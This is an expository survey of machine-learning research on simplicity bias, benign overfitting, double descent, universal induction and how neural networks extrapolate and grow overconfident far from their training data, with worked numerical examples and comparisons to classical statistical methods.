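A shortcut is a simple cue that predicts the label in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. To find out which cue a network relies on, experimenters train it on data in which two cues predict the label, then test it on data in which only one does. Shah and colleagues (2020) used synthetic datasets in this line of work. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), Shah and colleagues showed that excessive simplicity bias contributes to poor performance under distribution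 shift and to vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are small input changes chosen to cause errors.

Teney and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with collages of a handwritten digit from MNIST and a photograph from CIFAR-10. Both halves predicted the label during training. When only the photograph predicted the label at test time, a ReLU network was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing among ten classes. A nonlinearity optimized for the photographs made the network rely more on them, but with enough further training the network again relied mainly on the digits.

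Geirhos and colleagues (2019) reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, rely more on texture than on shape, and that increasing their reliance on shape improved accuracy and robustness. Later authors often cite this as an example of simplicity bias, but that interpretation requires a separate measurement showing that texture is the simpler cue.

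In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a network will switch from one cue to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Describing N labels takes L bits for a rule plus an average of h bits per label to correct the rule's predictions, or L + Nh bits in total. The simpler rule gives the shorter description when N is small, and the more accurate rule does when N is large, as in Watanabe's formula for free energy.

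In the first test, the label was whether a handwritten digit was 5 or more, and the digit's colour matched the label in 75% of images. A rule based on colour leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, while a perfect rule based on shape leaves none. If the shape rule took 4,000 more bits to describe, it would give a shorter total description of the rule and labels beyond about 4,900 images (4,000/0.81). The trained networks did switch from colour to shape as the training set grew, but gradually.

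In the second test, by contrast, extra data led networks to adopt a rule that would fail in any new environment. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. Half the images came from each of two environments with opposite pairings of colour and label, so colour alone was useless. A column of pixels at the edge of each image carried one of 50 watermarks belonging to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 watermarks could identify the environment and then read the label from the colour without error. Networks relied on shape when the training set was of intermediate size and switched to the watermarks when it was large.

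Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Marty and colleagues trained new networks at every data size and averaged the results over 3 to 10 runs. They also varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks. Across all configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

That agreement is less independent than it seems, because they estimated L using the same type of network. They trained it on data in which only one cue was informative, then added up its excess loss on new examples until learning levelled off. A rule therefore counts as short if this type of network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate cues predict which cue the network will rely on when both are present, but not that networks favour the shortest computer program.

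The method also requires someone to know the competing cues in advance. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* proposes looking for unknown ones by training a very low-capacity network on the task. If the network succeeds at a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades, the dataset probably contains a shortcut.

### Transformers

For functions of binary inputs, researchers often measure complexity by sensitivity, the number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all input patterns. With seven inputs, a constant function scores 0, a function that copies one input scores 1, and a majority vote scores about 2.2. A function drawn uniformly at random scores about 3.5. Parity, which outputs 1 if the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible score, 7, because flipping any input changes its output.

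Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) studied the simplicity bias of transformers that learn sparse Boolean functions, which depend on only a few of their inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024) addressed the opposite case in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*

The bias is already present in transformers before training. Teney and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, random weights and one random starting token, then had it generate 100 more tokens by always choosing the one with the highest score. Across 1,000 such networks, the sequences were fairly simple by the Lempel–Ziv measure. Replacing the model's GELUs with ReLUs made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine functions made them more complex, much as in the smaller networks.

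In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether one set of biases suits every task. They replaced the GELUs and the attention function of small GPT-2-style transformers with adjustable curves and optimized the curves for one dataset. They then froze the curves and used them in new networks trained from scratch on the same dataset or a different one.

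The experiments used eight algorithmic tasks, including addition, copying and checking whether parentheses balance. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the optimized transformers learned two to three times faster than the standard transformer. On the copying task, the standard transformer trained on sequences of 2 to 10 tokens and failed completely on longer ones. A different way of encoding position helped, and optimized curves helped further, but longer sequences remained a problem. The gains rarely carried over to another task unless the two were closely related, such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many optimized designs did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they were not optimized for.

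On a collection of children's stories, the best optimized designs changed next-token accuracy by between −0.1 and +2.4 percentage points across 12 model sizes. Code benefited more than English, and a design optimized for one language or code dataset usually worked about equally well on the others. Standard transformers therefore seem close to a good compromise for text but poorly suited to learning arithmetic. Teney and colleagues describe their models as tiny compared with leading language models and acknowledge that the differences may vanish with more data.

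### Whether "simple" means the same thing in each study

These studies don't share a definition of simplicity, so "networks prefer simple functions" could be a different claim each time.

| Study | A function counts as simple when |
|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Its list of outputs contains few distinct patterns |
| Teney and colleagues (2024) | It has low frequencies or low polynomial order, or its outputs compress well |
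| Teney and colleagues (2025) | Its output changes little along a line between two training inputs |
| Marty and colleagues | A network learns it from few examples |
| Chang and colleagues | It responds much more to coarse image features than to fine ones |

None of these measures is based on the number of parameters. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit the data.

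One reply to the objection is that the measures usually agree. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with the length of its shortest Boolean expression and with two measures of sensitivity, though the measures differ in which regularities they detect. Teney and colleagues (2024) found close correlations between frequency, polynomial order and compressibility in random networks.

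Measures of simplicity that agree on random networks can disagree on particular functions. Parity, for example, has a one-line description but is more sensitive than a typical random function. The remainder task also has a short rule, but its labels alternate rapidly. ReLU networks failed on its harder versions, so frequency predicted their behaviour better than description length did.

The measures can also give conflicting results on large models. Chang and colleagues worked with CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that score how well an image matches a text. They gradually smoothed the nonlinearity of one CLIP model, which should strengthen the model's bias towards simple functions. A measure based on total change in output stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. Their own measure, the ratio of the model's sensitivity to coarse features to its sensitivity to fine ones, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. They argue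 that total change cannot distinguish a complex function from a simple one with large outputs. For example, y = 10x changes ten times as much as y = x, although both are straight lines.

Experiments in which researchers alter a network after predicting the result answer the objection better than correlations do. In the remainder task, for example, Teney and colleagues raised a network's preferred frequency, and it then performed best on higher-frequency targets. Such results support a claim about one named measure on one type of task, not a general preference for whatever people would call simple.

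A stronger bias towards simplicity can help or hurt. In Chang and colleagues' tests, models with a stronger bias were more accurate under distribution shift but less resistant to adversarial attacks. The accuracy result conflicts with Shah and colleagues' finding on synthetic data, but the two could both hold if simple features were reliable in Chang's tests and misleading in Shah's.

### How long training remembers its starting weights

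Counting functions at random weights is informative about trained networks only if training preserves the preference for some functions over others. The 26-point gap in test accuracy that Das and colleagues found between starting scales is relevant here, but it disappeared under their well-tuned recipe, which also gave the study's highest accuracy, 94.2%.

They explain the difference with a model whose output is abx, where a and b are the weights. If x = 1 and the correct output is 1, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps keeps a² − b² constant. Training that starts at (3, 0) therefore ends near (3.02, 0.33), while training that starts at two small, equal, positive weights ends at (1, 1). Both solutions compute the same function, but their weights depend on where training started.

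A penalty of strength λ on the squared weights erases this trace. After training time t (the sum of the learning rates over all steps), a fraction e^(−2λt) of the trace remains. In one CIFAR-10 run, λt was about 0.94, which by this formula leaves 15% of the trace, and test accuracy still varied by 17.4 points. In another, λt was about 4.7, which leaves less than 0.01%, and accuracy varied by less than 1 point. Without a penalty, the noise from small batches and finite steps erases the trace much more slowly, at a rate that depends on the learning rate squared. This is why extending slow training to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference. Das and colleagues derive these time scales for linear networks and use them only as a guide for other networks.

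They conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the parameter-function map at initialization. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they varied only the scale of the starting weights, in networks with skip connections and batch normalization. In such networks the scale probably has little influence on how complex a random function is, given what Teney and colleagues (2024) found for layer normalization, which is closely related to batch normalization. Comparing starting scales would not reveal a preference common to all of them.

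Teney and colleagues also took an architecture biased towards simplicity and started gradient descent at weights that computed a complex function. Training did not end at a complex solution, so the architecture's bias can persist even when the effect of the starting weights is lost. Mingard and colleagues provide further evidence for small networks. They combined the random-weight frequencies with an estimate of how well functions fit the data, and accurately predicted which functions stochastic gradient descent would find.

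The comparison between σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 is more vulnerable to Das and colleagues' finding, because σ_w is the scale of the starting weights. A penalty that shrinks large weights could move a tanh network from the weakly biased range into the strongly biased one during training. The question remains open for larger systems. Das and colleagues list language model training among the most pressing cases to test, because other researchers have found that random seeds can affect it.

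## How deep networks differ from classical statistical models

Classical statistical methods also have to choose among functions that fit the data equally well, but the analyst writes the preference down before training starts. A smoothing spline, for example, is the curve f that minimises the sum of squared errors plus λ∫f″(x)²dx, where the integral measures the curve's total bending and λ sets how heavily bending is penalised. Anyone who reads the formula can tell that the method favours straight lines and departs from them only when doing so reduces the squared error by more than it adds to the penalty.

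Linear regression is parametric because the analyst fixes its form and number of weights in advance. The next four methods in the table are non-parametric, so their complexity can grow with the data. The nearest-neighbour method averages the outputs of the k training examples closest to the new input. A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as a random draw, and its kernel sets how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. Tree ensembles include boosted decision trees.

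| Method | Where the bias is stated | Can it be read off in advance? | Guarantee | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The formula | Yes | Confidence intervals | The true relation is linear, with independent noise |
| Nearest neighbours | The distance measure and k | Yes | Consistency | k grows without limit, but more slowly than the data |
| Smoothing splines | The penalty on bending | Yes | Best possible rate of learning | The target is smooth and λ is well chosen |
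| Gaussian process | The kernel | Yes | A probability for every range of outputs | The target is a typical draw from the stated process |
| Tree ensembles | The rules for splitting and combining | Partly | Consistency for some versions | Restrictions on the splits or on the target |
| Deep networks | Spread over the whole training recipe | Only in special cases | Fast rates for some classes of network | The target has a suitable structure and training finds a near-best fit |

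A deep network has a fixed number of weights, so it is formally a parametric model. In practice, it can fit almost any data set of the size people train it on, as a non-parametric model would, but without an explicit preference among the functions that fit the data.

### Confidence intervals and consistency

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. In linear regression, the usual procedure has this property only if the true relation has the assumed form. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The best straight line, y = x − 1/6, gives 0.333 at x = 0.5, where the true value is 0.25. With 10,000 examples, the usual interval at that point is about 0.333 ± 0.002, and more data would only narrow it around the wrong value.

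Consistency is a weaker guarantee and needs weaker assumptions. The Bayes risk is the lowest error any predictor could achieve on a given source of data. Lafon and Thomas (2021), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, define a method as consistent if its expected error approaches the Bayes risk as the number of examples, n, grows without limit. The nearest-neighbour method is consistent for every source of data with a fixed number of numerical inputs, provided that the number of neighbours, k, grows without limit while k/n falls to zero. But consistency alone does not bound the error for any particular number of examples.

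### How much data a smooth function needs

Statisticians assume that the target function is smooth so that they can say how fast the error falls as the number of training examples, n, grows. The minimax rate is the fastest rate at which any method can reduce its worst-case error over a class of targets. For functions of d inputs with β bounded derivatives, the minimax squared error falls in proportion to n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

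The case β = 1, in which the function's steepness is limited, shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a method estimates the function at a point by averaging the outputs of all examples in a surrounding cube of side h. The function can vary within the cube by an amount proportional to h, which adds about h² to the squared error. The cube contains about nhᵈ examples, so noise adds about 1/(nhᵈ). A larger cube increases the first term and reduces the second. The two are equal when h = n^(−1/(2+d)), and the squared error is then about n^(−2/(2+d)). No method can improve on that exponent for the whole class.

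With one input, the error falls as n^(−2/3), so halving it takes 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, times as much data. With ten inputs, it falls as n^(−1/6), and halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times as much. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each), so halving the error would take 2¹⁵³⁷ times as much data, a factor with more than 460 digits. Networks learn to classify these photographs from 50,000 examples, so the photographs and their labels must have far more structure than limited steepness.

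### Targets built from small parts

Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, identified one such structure, in which the target is composed of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error falls at the rate for the hardest of these functions, with its number of variables in place of d. For example, a function of ten inputs might combine them two at a time, then combine the results two at a time, and so on. If every part has β = 1, the error falls as n^(−1/2), and halving it takes 4 times as much data, compared with 64 times without this structure.

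A deep network can represent such a target layer by layer, so it needs only enough weights to approximate each small part. Averaging over nearby examples misses this structure, because two inputs can be far apart in ten dimensions and still agree on every intermediate result. Schmidt-Hieber's theorem requires a sparse network, in which most weights are zero and the number of non-zero weights suits the problem, and it requires training to come close to the lowest possible loss. Ordinary gradient descent on a dense network does not guarantee either condition.

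Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Near-Minimax Optimal Estimation With Shallow ReLU Neural Networks*, compared networks with one hidden layer to all linear methods. A linear method predicts with a weighted sum of the training outputs, where the weights depend only on the inputs. Every kernel method with a fixed kernel is linear in this sense, including the infinitely wide networks of the kernel limit. The targets were functions that a layer of ReLU neurons, possibly infinitely many, can express with a limited total weight. With ten input variables and n training examples, the network's error falls as n^(−13/23), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 3.4 times as much data. No linear method's error can fall faster than n^(−3/13), a rate at which halving the error takes about 20 times as much data.

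The gap arises because a fixed kernel's building blocks are set before any outputs are used, whereas a network can place its bends to fit the outputs. But this class of targets is defined in a way that suits networks, and kernel methods achieve the minimax rate on many ordinary classes of smooth functions. The theorem also applies to the network with the lowest penalised loss, which training may not find.

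### Tables of data

Tree ensembles long did better than deep networks on data tables, such as tables of ages, prices or blood-test results. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, compared the two on 45 datasets and found that the trees did better with around 10,000 examples. They traced part of the gap to inductive bias. The networks learned functions that were too smooth, and uninformative columns harmed them more than they harmed the trees.

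The lead of boosted trees over deep networks on tabular data has since narrowed. Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer called TabPFN on millions of synthetic tables. It predicts the missing labels in a new table without further training, and it outperformed tuned boosted trees on tables of up to 10,000 rows. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of tabular methods, found that boosted trees were still competitive. Networks caught up when they had more computing time and researchers combined several of them. Pre-trained models did best on small tables.

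*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, August 2026) still cites tabular data as a case that the bias of standard ReLU networks does not suit. The evidence it cites concerns networks trained from scratch on each table. TabPFN gets much of its bias from the program that generates its synthetic training tables, so its designers specified part of that bias explicitly.

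### Benign overfitting

The dispute over how much deep networks differ from classical statistical models began when Zhang and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels of training images with random ones and found that standard networks still learned them almost perfectly. The same networks generalized well when trained on the true labels, even without the usual regularization. A model that fits noisy training data perfectly but still performs well on new data is usually said to show "benign overfitting".

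The classical theory of classification measures a class of functions by its VC dimension, V, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Lafon and Thomas give a standard inequality for two labels, in which the largest gap between training error and true error anywhere in the class, averaged over training sets of size n, is at most 4√(V ln(n+1)/n). For a linear classifier with ten features, V is at most 11, so with 50,000 examples the bound is about 20 percentage points. If a class can label all 50,000 training inputs in every possible way, the bound is above 1,300 percentage points, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 100.

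One defence of the classical account is that training reaches only a small subset of the functions a network could compute. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the results on random labels count against this defence. If the set of reachable functions were small enough, training error would have to stay close to true error. True error on random labels is high because nobody can predict them, so training error would have to be high too, but it was nearly zero.

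If a model fits noisy data perfectly, its error on new examples stays above its training error however much data it has. Suppose chance makes 15% of labels wrong, so that even the best classifier errs on 15% of new examples. A model with no training errors then has a gap of at least 15 percentage points between the two error rates. A guarantee for such a model therefore cannot rely on showing that the gap shrinks to zero.

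Wilson argues that classical models, like deep networks, can fit noise and still generalize from structured data. His penalized polynomial of order 150 described both simple and complex data reasonably well, and it could also fit pure noise exactly. On CIFAR-10, a Gaussian process fitted every training label, including deliberately altered ones, and its accuracy on new photographs declined steadily as the share of altered labels rose.

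A simple Gaussian process shows how a model can fit its data exactly and still predict well. Its kernel describes an unknown constant plus an independent spike at every input, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Given 100 readings at different inputs that average 5, the model reproduces each reading exactly, because the spikes absorb the differences. At any new input it predicts 500/101, or about 4.95. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Bartlett and colleagues found a similar division in high-dimensional linear regression, between a simple component that predicts well and a spiky one that fits the noise.

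"Benign" refers to the average error. A model that fits its training data perfectly gives the wrong label at the exact input of a mislabelled training point. The spikes in this example have no width, but those of a continuous function do, so it may give some nearby inputs the same label.

### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error falls as a model gains parameters, then rises as the model begins to fit noise. In double descent, test error falls again beyond the interpolation threshold, the point at which the model first becomes able to fit every training example.

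Even linear regression can produce the peak. Suppose there are 100 training examples, each with d independent standard normal inputs, and training picks the weight vector with the smallest norm among those that fit best. Noise of variance σ² in the outputs then adds σ²d/(99 − d) to the expected squared error on new examples when d is below 99, and 100σ²/(d − 101) when d is above 101. The added error is about σ² at d = 50, 98σ² at d = 98, 100σ² at d = 102, σ² again at d = 200, and 0.11σ² at d = 1,000. Near d = 100, the model has barely enough freedom to fit the noise and can only do it with very large weights. With many more inputs, it can fit the noise by changing each weight slightly.

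Extra inputs can also increase error. If the true relation depends equally on all 1,000 inputs, the shortest weights recover on average only a tenth of the true weights' squared length. Total error falls a second time only if the new inputs are informative enough or the signal is concentrated in a few strong directions. The features in Wilson's linear demonstration are informative because each is the correct answer plus independent noise. Each added feature is therefore another measurement of the answer, which would help many other methods too.

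For neural networks, Lafon and Thomas locate the threshold using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples on which a training procedure still reaches almost zero training error. This number depends on the optimizer and training time as well as the number of weights. Double descent can therefore appear as a network grows, as training continues, or as the penalty on large weights falls. They illustrate this with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong, but the general rule remains an informal hypothesis.

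Wilson traces double descent back to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, and notes that the 2019 paper that made it famous also demonstrated it with random forests. Curth and colleagues (2023) objected that, for several classical methods, the second fall in test error comes from a poor way of counting parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that the curve returns to the classical U shape when the horizontal axis shows the effective number of parameters, though the analysis did not cover deep networks.

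Wilson's explanation also relies on an effective number of parameters. He adds up λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) over the eigenvalues λᵢ of the loss's curvature, where α is a constant, so directions in which the loss rises steeply count almost fully and flat ones hardly count. In his experiments this total rose up to the threshold, then fell along with the test error. He suggests that flat solutions make up a larger share of all solutions in larger networks, so training is more likely to find them. In support, he cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a network fitted the data. These networks generalized about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent, which suggests that good generalization may not require the bias of that optimizer.

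### What remains distinctive

The demonstrations refute the claim that only deep networks can fit noise and still generalize. But a network is still harder to interpret than a polynomial. The polynomial's penalty is part of its formula, whereas Wilson says researchers are still in the early stages of understanding how scale and other factors shape the implicit preferences of networks.

He finds the real differences in three other properties, though he calls each only relatively distinctive. One is representation learning, the feature learning that the kernel limit leaves out. Photographs of two faces turned to the same angle may differ at almost every pixel, but a network trained to predict the angle can learn to represent them similarly. A kernel can also be learned from data, though networks do this relatively efficiently when there are many inputs. Representation learning matters more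 than overfitting for predicting a model's behaviour, because a network's measure of which inputs are close is known only after training, whereas the user of a nearest-neighbour method chooses that measure.

Simple curves through weight space connect networks trained from different starting weights, and training loss stays near zero along these curves. This property is called mode connectivity. Researchers had expected regions of high loss to separate the networks. The networks along such a curve make different predictions on new inputs, so near-zero training loss is compatible with a continuous range of behaviours, all of which ordinary training can reach.

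Wilson uses "relative universality" to mean that one design works across many kinds of data. Transformers have replaced specialised designs in several fields, and a language model trained on text can forecast numerical time series about as well as models built for that purpose. He attributes this to networks being biased towards solutions with short descriptions, which real data also tends to have.

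### Whether a preference for simplicity is justified

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may prefer simple functions but ask why this preference should lead to correct predictions. In the classical theory, functions from a class of low capacity have training errors close to their true errors for any source of data, however complex the individual functions are. For example, a class might contain just two classifiers, each a random table of a million labels. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the true error of either exceeds its training error by at most 1.4 percentage points. Conversely, the sine curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but their class has infinite VC dimension.

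They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function, which always depends on the chosen language or parametrization. They think that calling a short description or a small weight vector "simple" makes a substantive assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable.

Wilson offers compression bounds as a partial answer. These cap a trained model's true error using its training error and the length of its description. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such a bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen language, which is an assumption about the problem.

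The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Wilson's theorem is related to the classical one. In a suitable code fixed in advance, fewer than 2ᵏ functions have descriptions shorter than k bits, so the functions with short descriptions form a small class. The analyst can also check the assumption by measuring the training error and the compressed size. But the bound does not explain why networks trained on real photographs are both accurate and compressible. The classical theory has a similar gap, since low capacity does not guarantee a low training error.

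Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to supply the missing reason. The first is to assume that the world is simple, which they think is too sweeping to explain much. The second is to point to the people who collect and organise data, and who may leave simple patterns for a machine to find. This is more plausible for a curated set of images than for text gathered from the internet. The third is to argue one domain at a time. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for images, whose statistics follow power laws that they think deep networks are well suited to exploit. This third approach is the most useful for deriving a bound, because researchers can test assumptions about images against real images. The resulting guarantee would not extend to other domains without a new argument.

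### Universal induction

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, doubt that past success can justify an inductive bias. If every possible next problem is equally compatible with the many problems a learner has already solved, the no-free-lunch counting argument applies again, with problems in place of inputs.

The size of a function class is also not enough to choose between functions that fit the same data. In their example, a line and a cubic again fit the same three points, with all arithmetic done modulo 19. The line f(x) = x belongs to a class of 361 straight lines, and the cubic x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) belongs to a class of 361 cubics with the same two leading terms. Both classes are equally small, so capacity gives no reason to choose the line.

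Their answer builds on Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted average of all computer programs and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. The loss on each outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor gave it. If a 20-bit program predicts a sequence well, the weighted average's total loss is at most about 20 bits higher than that program's, however long the sequence is.

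Ebtekar and colleagues then let the programs read from a store of everything the learner can already access, such as software libraries and the web. A program counts as short if it needs little code beyond what is in the store, so the bias favours what is accessible to the learner rather than what is simple in an absolute sense. They prove that the average's loss exceeds any rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the store lacks.

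No computer can run this method. Sterkenburg presents an argument by Hilary Putnam that rules out any computable substitute with the same guarantee. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The predictor then has a log loss of at least one bit at every step, while a program that generates the sequence has none. Ebtekar and colleagues accept this limit and present their method as an ideal for unlimited computing power. They describe the evidence that current AI systems approximate it as preliminary.

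Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity contributes anything to the result. The proof needs only a positive weight for every rival, so other positive weights would also work, with different constants. Ebtekar and colleagues largely avoid this objection by giving up absolute simplicity, but they can then guarantee only that no accessible rival would do much better. The predictions could still be poor. They also use "requires" in their title, but conclude only that theirs is the only known answer.

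Even for the ideal predictor, a limit on total loss does little to prevent a single bad prediction. With an allowance of 20 bits, it can still assign a probability of about one in a million to an outcome to which the rival program correctly assigned a probability of 1.

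## Behaviour on inputs unlike the training data

Two models can fit the same training data and do equally well on new inputs from the same source, yet give very different outputs on inputs unlike that data. For example, models trained on y = x² with inputs between −1 and 1 may all be accurate in that range but disagree widely at x = 3, where the correct answer is 9.

| Model | Output at x = 3 (truth 9) | Output at x = 10 (truth 100) | What it does beyond the data |
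|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic regression | 9 | 100 | Follows the fitted parabola |
| Linear regression | 0.33 | 0.33 | Stays at the average of the training outputs |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | Repeats the output of the last example |
| ReLU network that keeps its slope at the edge | 5 | 19 | Rises by 2 per unit |
| Gaussian process | 0.31 | 0.00 | Returns to its prior mean |

The Gaussian process has a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a kernel under which outputs a distance d apart have correlation exp(−d²/2). To keep the arithmetic simple, the process is fitted only to the examples at −1, 0 and 1. The standard deviation of its predictions is zero at the examples and 0.99 at x = 3, almost the prior value of 1, which shows that the examples carry little information about x = 3. But the correct answer is nearly nine standard deviations from the prediction, because the analyst chose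 a prior variance too small for a function that reaches 9.

With enough examples, every model in the table except the straight line fits the data between −1 and 1 closely. Testing them on held-out inputs from that range would therefore not show which of them is accurate at 3. Quadratic regression is accurate there because the analyst guessed the right formula. If the true function levelled off at 1, nearest neighbour would be right and quadratic regression would be badly wrong.

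### Straight lines beyond the data

The graph of a ReLU network consists of finitely many flat pieces, so its output along any ray from the origin eventually follows a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that for a network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the kernel limit, the slope along the ray comes within ε of a constant at a distance proportional to 1/ε. The constant depends on the training data and the direction, so the theorem doesn't give the 5 in the table. That figure assumes that the network keeps exactly the slope it should have at x = 1.

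Xu and colleagues also saw this behaviour outside the kernel limit, in ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Straight lines fitted to the outputs outside the training range accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets and generally succeeded on linear ones.

Success on a linear target also depends on where the training inputs lie. A second theorem shows that the same kind of network converges to the correct linear function as examples accumulate, if the inputs come from a connected region that every ray from the origin passes through. When the researchers restricted some inputs to positive values, the errors outside the training range became much larger. They compare the restricted data to photographs in which camels appear only in deserts, so that some combinations of features are missing.

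Knowing that a network uses ReLUs is enough to predict that it will miss a parabola far from the data. Transformers mostly use GELUs or similar functions, which the theorem does not cover. A GELU outputs xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The output grows like x for large positive inputs and approaches zero for large negative ones, so one might expect a GELU network to diverge on one side and level off on the other.

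Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found in *Exactness at Inference* that the output of a GELU network usually diverges on both sides of the training range. They trained a network with 64 hidden GELUs on y = x² between −3 and 3. The input had a positive weight in 34 units, which grow to the right, and a negative weight in the other 30, which grow to the left. Far from the data, the output's slope was +5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 the output was about 1,100, while the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception had only positive input weights and levelled off on the left. A network of sigmoids, S-shaped units that flatten in both directions, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

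Rocha and colleagues propose that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A ReLU network can learn y = |x| and extrapolate it with almost no error, because the function consists of two straight pieces. The training data must also cover every piece. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on only three of them does not produce the other 47.

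A model that can represent the right function may still fail to learn it. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) gave a single neuron the exact formula of its target, x + sin²(ax), and trained it to learn the frequency a. The correct value was 1 and a started between 0.7 and 1.3, but only a small minority of runs reached 1. Most settled at nearby values where small changes to a no longer lowered the loss.

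The rule proposed by Rocha and colleagues is about exact agreement, which users may not need. Between −6 and 6, their GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did, so a model with the wrong structure can stay useful for some distance beyond its data. The rule is also hard to apply before deployment, because checking it requires knowing the process that generated the data.

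### Confidence far from the data

A classifier usually computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. The largest probability is the classifier's confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, for almost every input, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as the input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers.

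The proof uses the same straight lines. Far enough along a ray, every score is a linear function of distance, so the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit. If two classes have scores 2α and α at distance α, the confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + e^(−α)), which is 73% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 5. The theorem requires only that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in any of the network's flat pieces, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

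The researchers then scaled up the pixel values of random noise images until networks trained on four image datasets reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1. The theorem requires an unlimited input range, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the scaled inputs are not valid images. When the researchers clipped the scaled values to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images.

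Radial basis function networks avoid the problem because each score is a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training examples, so all scores approach zero far away. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance beyond which the class probabilities are nearly equal. For example, a network might have ten classes, bumps that fall as exp(−r²) with distance r, and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 100 in total. Each class then has a probability between 9% and 11% at any input more than 2.64 units from every training example.

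Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes on noise images and on the worst cases they could find near those images. For CIFAR-10, the share of clipped noise images with over 95% confidence fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, and test error did not rise. The training did not help on unfamiliar photographs that resembled the training data. Average confidence stayed at 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes. Scaling up an input could still produce 99.9% confidence, as the theorem requires.

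*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network's architecture, whose score dominates the others far from the training data. It proves that confidence in the original classes cannot become arbitrarily high there. Designers can therefore establish some facts about the network's behaviour on distant inputs before training, but low confidence on those inputs does not make predictions near the training data correct.

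### Drift towards a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as high-dimensional inputs such as photographs become less like the training data, a network's predictions often drift towards the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would give the lowest training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each class. For a model trained with squared error, it is the average of the target values in the training data.

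Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets, using three loss functions. They measured the shift by how well a simple classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. As the shift increased, the predictions moved closer, on average, to the optimal constant.

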